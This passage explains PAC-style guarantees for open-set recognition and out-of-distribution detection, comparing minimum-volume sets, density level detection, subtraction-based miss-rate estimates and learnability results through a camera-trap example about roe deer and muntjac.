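Conformal p-values control how often a system rejects known inputs but do not limit the miss rate. Some results in the tradition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning do limit it. A PAC guarantee bounds an error rate with a stated probability over the draw of a finite sample. For example, the guarantee might be that, with 95% probability, the system misses at most 10% of unknown inputs. Such a bound on misses requires an assumption about the unknown inputs as well as known data, and the designer often can't check that assumption.

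### Unknown inputs inside the accepted region

Suppose a system accepts some region A of feature space, however small. If the unknown inputs can follow any distribution, they can all fall inside A, and the miss rate is then 1. This is true for any classifier, score and number of training photographs, unless the system rejects everything.

Bounding the accepted region does not change this, because all the unknown inputs may still lie close to the training data. If every accepted input lies within a distance D of the training data, then

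miss rate ≤ share of unknown inputs within D of a training example

This holds for every distribution of unknown inputs, but known data don't reveal the share on the right-hand side either.

### A cap on the density of unknown inputs

One assumption that gives a number is that unknown inputs cannot cluster too tightly. If their probability density p never exceeds M, then

miss rate = ∫_A p(x) dx ≤ M × volume of A

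The bound depends on the whole accepted volume, not on the share that is open space. In the earlier example, a cautious system accepts 2 units of volume, half of them open, and a lax one accepts 100 units, a tenth of them open. With M = 0.005, the cautious system misses at most 1% of unknown inputs and the lax one at most 50%, although the lax one has the lower open space risk. To bound the misses that fall in open space, the designer has to multiply the open space risk by both M and the accepted volume.

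In high dimensions, the bound is very sensitive to how far the unknown inputs spread. Suppose the accepted region is a ball in 100 dimensions. If the unknown inputs are spread evenly over a ball with a 3% larger radius, that ball has about 20 times the volume of the accepted region, and the bound is about 5%. If they are spread evenly over a ball with half the radius, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

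The designer can avoid computing volumes by using a reference distribution μ, such as a large collection of photographs of other animals. M then limits how many times more common any kind of input can be among the unknowns than in the collection. If muntjac make up 1% of the collection and every unknown animal at the site is a muntjac like those in the collection, M is 100. A system that accepts 0.1% of the collection therefore misses at most 10% of the muntjac at the site. If the collection contains nothing like a muntjac, no finite M is valid.

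### Small regions that contain most known inputs

Under a density cap, the designer wants the smallest region that still accepts most known inputs, which statisticians call a minimum-volume set. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) gave what they describe as the first explicit finite-sample bounds for estimating such a set.

The designer fixes N candidate regions before looking at the n training examples. From these, the method picks the smallest region that contains at least a share 1 − α − φ of the examples, where

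φ = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region then has both of these properties:

- It contains at least a share 1 − α − 2φ of all known inputs.
- Its volume is no larger than that of the smallest candidate that truly contains a share 1 − α.

The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate region's share of the training examples is within φ of its true share. The smallest candidate whose true share is at least 1 − α therefore contains at least 1 − α − φ of the examples and qualifies, so the method picks a region no larger than that one. The chosen region also contains at least 1 − α − φ of the examples, so its true share is at least 1 − α − 2φ.

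With 1,000 candidates, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the false rejection rate is guaranteed to be at most 19.6% with 1,000 examples and 9.6% with 10,000. Scott and Nowak also cover infinite families through their VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Balls in 10 dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so reducing 2φ to 0.05 in their bound takes about 9 million examples.

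Once the method has chosen a region, the designer can bound the miss rate by multiplying the region's volume by M. The theorem does not itself provide this bound, but it guarantees that no candidate region with the desired false rejection rate would have given a smaller one.

### Density levels and the open-set objective

Instead of fixing the share of known inputs to accept, the designer can put a price on volume. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, accept an input where the density of the known data relative to μ exceeds a level ρ. They show that this rule minimises

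(1/(1 + ρ)) × share of known inputs rejected + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) × share of μ accepted

If unknown inputs follow μ, the second share is the miss rate, and ρ reflects how common unknown inputs are and how bad a miss is compared with a false rejection. If 1% of inputs are unknown and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, ρ is 0.01 × 50/0.99, or about 0.5.

Multiplying the expression by (1 + ρ)/ρ gives the share of μ accepted plus 1/ρ times the share of known inputs rejected. This resembles the open-set objective of Scheirer and colleagues, R_O + λR_E, with 1/ρ in place of λ. The table compares the terms.

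| | Open-set objective | Minimum-volume set | Density level detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for accepting too much | Open part of the accepted volume, divided by all of it | Whole accepted volume | Whole accepted region, measured by μ |
| Errors on known inputs | Training errors, including other known classes accepted as the target | Share rejected, limited to α | Share rejected |
| Balance between the two | Weight λ | The limit α | Weight 1/ρ |
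| Finite-sample result | None | Bounds on rejected share and volume | Learning rate under conditions on the density |

Scheirer and colleagues' penalty excludes accepted volume near the training data, as if no unknown input could lie there. The other two penalties count this volume, which is necessary for a bound on the miss rate.

Steinwart and colleagues trained an SVM to separate known data from artificial points drawn from μ. They proved in 2005 that the SVM's risk approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, but they gave no rate. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, give a rate under two conditions, which limit how much of the space has a density close to ρ and how the data behave near the boundary of the accepted region. The rate ranges from very slow to nearly as fast as 1/n, depending on how well the conditions hold. Scott and Nowak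 need no such conditions because they compare the chosen region only with the other candidates, not with the best possible region as Steinwart and colleagues do.

In an experiment on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, Steinwart and colleagues' SVM had a lower risk than a one-class SVM at nearly every ρ. They used uniformly distributed points as the anomalies, so the test measured the accepted volume rather than the detection of real attacks. They acknowledge that the comparison may have been unfair to the one-class SVM, which does not use a reference distribution.

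### Recovering the scores of unknown inputs by subtraction

A sample from the place of use can replace assumptions about volume. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use a clean sample of known inputs and an unlabelled sample that contains a fraction β of unknown ones. Each input gets a novelty score, and the system accepts it if the score is at most t. Let F_k(t), F_m(t) and F_u(t) be the shares of known, mixed and unknown inputs with scores of at most t. Since the mixed sample combines the other two,

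F_m(t) = (1 − β)F_k(t) + βF_u(t)

and therefore

F_u(t) = (F_m(t) − (1 − β)F_k(t)) / β

F_u(t) is the miss rate. Suppose β is 0.1 and 95% of known inputs and 87% of mixed inputs score below the threshold. The miss rate is then (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 15%. If the measured 87% is wrong by one percentage point, the estimate changes by ten points, to 5% or 25%, because the formula divides the error by β.

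To set the threshold, the algorithm takes the highest score at which the estimated miss rate is at most q. Liu and colleagues prove that if both samples contain n independent examples and

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × ((2 − β)/(εβ))²

then the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses a standard inequality that limits the largest gap between a sample's distribution and the true one. The factor (2 − β)/β comes from adding the errors in F_m and F_k after the subtraction has multiplied them by 1/β and (1 − β)/β.

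Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, using q = ε = 0.05, requires about 7,900 examples in each sample if half of the mixed inputs are unknown, 315,000 if 10% are, and 35 million if 1% are. The theorem treats the score as fixed, so the clean sample should contain only photographs that were not used to train the detector.

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations with nine features, an Isolation Forest as the detector and a target detection rate of 98%. It detected only 71% of unknown inputs on average when each sample had 100 examples and 1% of the mixed inputs were unknown. With 10,000 examples and 10% unknown, it detected 97.5%. The theorem is very conservative, since it would have required about 860,000 examples to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved in the second case. On six standard data sets, the false rejection rate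 ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data and on β.

The designer also has to know β or an upper limit on it. In the example, using 0.12 instead of the true 0.1 raises the estimated miss rate from 15% to 28%, which leads to a stricter threshold. Using 0.09 lowers the estimate to 6%, a dangerous underestimate. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit preserves the guarantee if unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones, in the sense that F_k(t) is at least F_m(t) at every threshold. But in their experiments, overestimating β by at most 0.01 increased the false rejection rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

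Labelling a random sample from the site would give both an estimate of β and examples of the unknown species. If 1,000 labelled photographs include 100 unknown animals, the designer can estimate a 15% miss rate directly with a standard error of 3.6 points. Subtraction would need about 12,000 examples in each sample to match this precision, even if β were known exactly. It is therefore most useful when labelling is expensive and β is known from another source, such as earlier surveys.

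The method also requires the known animals to look the same in both samples. Suppose that 94% of known animals at the site score below the threshold, instead of the 95% in the clean sample. If the true miss rate is 15%, F_m is 0.861, and subtraction gives an estimate of 6%, less than half the true rate.

Future unknown inputs must also resemble those in the mixed sample, although their proportion may change. If capercaillies were the only unknown animals in that sample, the guarantee does not cover muntjac that arrive later.

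### Training against uniform unknowns

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) sought a guarantee that doesn't require a sample of the inputs the classifier will meet in use, in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*. They train a classifier on the known data plus artificial unknown inputs, spread uniformly over the part of feature space where no known inputs occur. Their first main theorem bounds the gap between the risk computed from these data and the true risk. Part of the bound shrinks as the samples grow. The rest does not, and its size can't be determined from the known data because it includes a measure of how much the true unknown inputs differ from the uniform ones.

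A further theorem removes that part and gives an error rate close to 1/√n, but it needs a strong assumption. The family of classifiers must include one that perfectly separates known from unknown inputs over the whole space, and it must be possible to combine that classifier's rejections with any other classifier in the family. The assumption helps because such a classifier is correct wherever the unknown inputs lie. It fails if even a few muntjac have the same features as roe deer.

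With finite data, the learned classifier may wrongly accept a thin strip around the known data. The strip contains few uniformly sampled points, but it could contain every muntjac photograph. Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability allows the required sample size to depend on the distribution of unknown inputs, so a designer who doesn't know that distribution can't calculate how many photographs are enough.

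The theorem's conditions also conflict for continuous data. They require the ratio of the known density to the density of the artificial points to belong to the function space of a Gaussian kernel. Functions in that space are analytic, so any of them that is zero throughout a region of positive volume is zero everywhere. But the ratio must be zero throughout the region where only unknown inputs occur. A different kernel might avoid the conflict, but it would need its own proof.

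The practical algorithm, AOSR, replaces the kernel method with an Isolation Forest, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. AOSR had an F-measure of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for OpenMax, when the known classes were from CIFAR-10 and the unknown inputs were resized scene photographs. Its accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 examples on an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, but the unknown inputs in that test were uniformly distributed, as the method assumes.

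### When a system can learn to reject

A more general question is whether any algorithm can approach the lowest possible error, whatever the unknown distribution. Fang and colleagues studied this in a 2022 conference paper and an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm's expected excess error falls to zero as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of known and unknown distributions.

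If every pair is allowed, the known and unknown classes can overlap, which makes the problem unlearnable for any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Suppose some roe deer and some muntjac have identical features. The system should accept these inputs when muntjac are rare and reject them when muntjac are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

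Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, some classifier in the family rejects it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension when its outputs are reduced to "known" and "unknown".
- There is no limit on how many distinct inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

Ordinary neural networks on a continuous feature space usually meet these conditions. In standard supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension makes a problem learnable.

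One of their positive results applies when there are finitely many possible inputs and none can be both known and unknown. With a single known class and a family of classifiers that includes the one that accepts everything, the problem is learnable exactly when the family contains every possible classifier except perhaps the one that rejects everything. It can then be learned by accepting an input only if it is identical to a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and with m possible inputs and n training examples, its average false rejection rate is at most m/(en). For 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 examples, that bound is 3.7%. Digital photographs are also finite in number, but the number of possible 224 by 224 pixel colour images has more than 360,000 digits, so the rule would reject nearly every new photograph of a roe deer.

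Another positive result assumes that the known data follow one of finitely many distributions in a bounded space. The problem is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single classifier can come close to the lowest error on known inputs and to the lowest error on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that researchers have only finitely many data sets. But a designer with one data set doesn't know which finite list contains the distribution that produced it.

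Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can determine during training how many examples it needs, and that number can depend on the distribution. They assume that the algorithm can use any classifier and that known and unknown inputs occupy separate regions. The table shows when the problem is learnable under further conditions.

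| Further condition | One sample size for all distributions | Sample size may vary |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The two regions are more than τ apart | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter | Yes |
| The known or the unknown density is smooth to a stated degree | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter | Yes |
| The known region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
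| The known region is convex and its inputs have a density | No | Yes |

The smoothness condition limits how fast the density can change between nearby points. When it applies to the unknown inputs, it also caps their density, because a tall enough peak with gently sloping sides would contain more than 100% of the probability.

Open space has a role in a PAC guarantee when known and unknown inputs are more than τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input only if that input could not be unknown under any pair of distributions consistent with the training data. With this separation, it accepts exactly the inputs within τ of some training example, which are the inputs outside open space as Bendale and Boult define it, with r = τ. The miss rate is zero for every sample size, and the false rejection rate falls as new training examples cover more of the known inputs.

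Filling the gaps can take a lot of data. Suppose the known inputs lie in a 10 by 10 square and τ is 1. We can divide the square into 225 cells with diagonals shorter than 1, so the system accepts any new input that shares a cell with a training example. The average false rejection rate is then at most 225/(en), or 8.3% for 1,000 examples. In a 10-dimensional cube with sides of 10, the same calculation needs about 10¹⁵ cells, and guaranteeing an average rate of at most 5% takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ examples. Real features usually fill much less of the space, and the designer can measure the false rejection rate on held-out photographs instead of relying on this bound.

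The zero miss rate depends entirely on τ, which cannot be confirmed from known data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that good results in practice may partly reflect favourable benchmarks, and give ImageNet with ImageNet-O as an example of geometric separation. That example is questionable for learned features, because ImageNet-O consists of images that a network confidently mistook for known classes. In Chen and colleagues' tests on aircraft, more than half of the high-confidence unknown images lay within the distance limits they tried, so a τ as large as those limits would also have been wrong.

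### A limit on where the system may answer

Liu and colleagues correctly object that earlier open-set methods, including the 1-vs-Set machine and the W-SVM, neither let a designer set the detection rate nor guarantee one. The formal property of Scheirer, Bendale and Boult concerns where a system may assign a known class, and they did not set out to bound the detection rate.

A distance limit excludes every input beyond it, however often such inputs occur, and an unlucky sample can't undo the exclusion. PAC bounds for known data, like conformal guarantees, don't ensure this.

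The difference matters most when an adversary chooses the inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a PAC guarantee on detection makes no sense in that setting, because there is no fixed distribution of unknown inputs, and that another kind of safety guarantee is needed. A bounded accepted region is one candidate, since it restricts which feature vectors an adversary can use. But an adversary can still aim for the inside of the region, as the attacks that imitated OpenMax's class means did.
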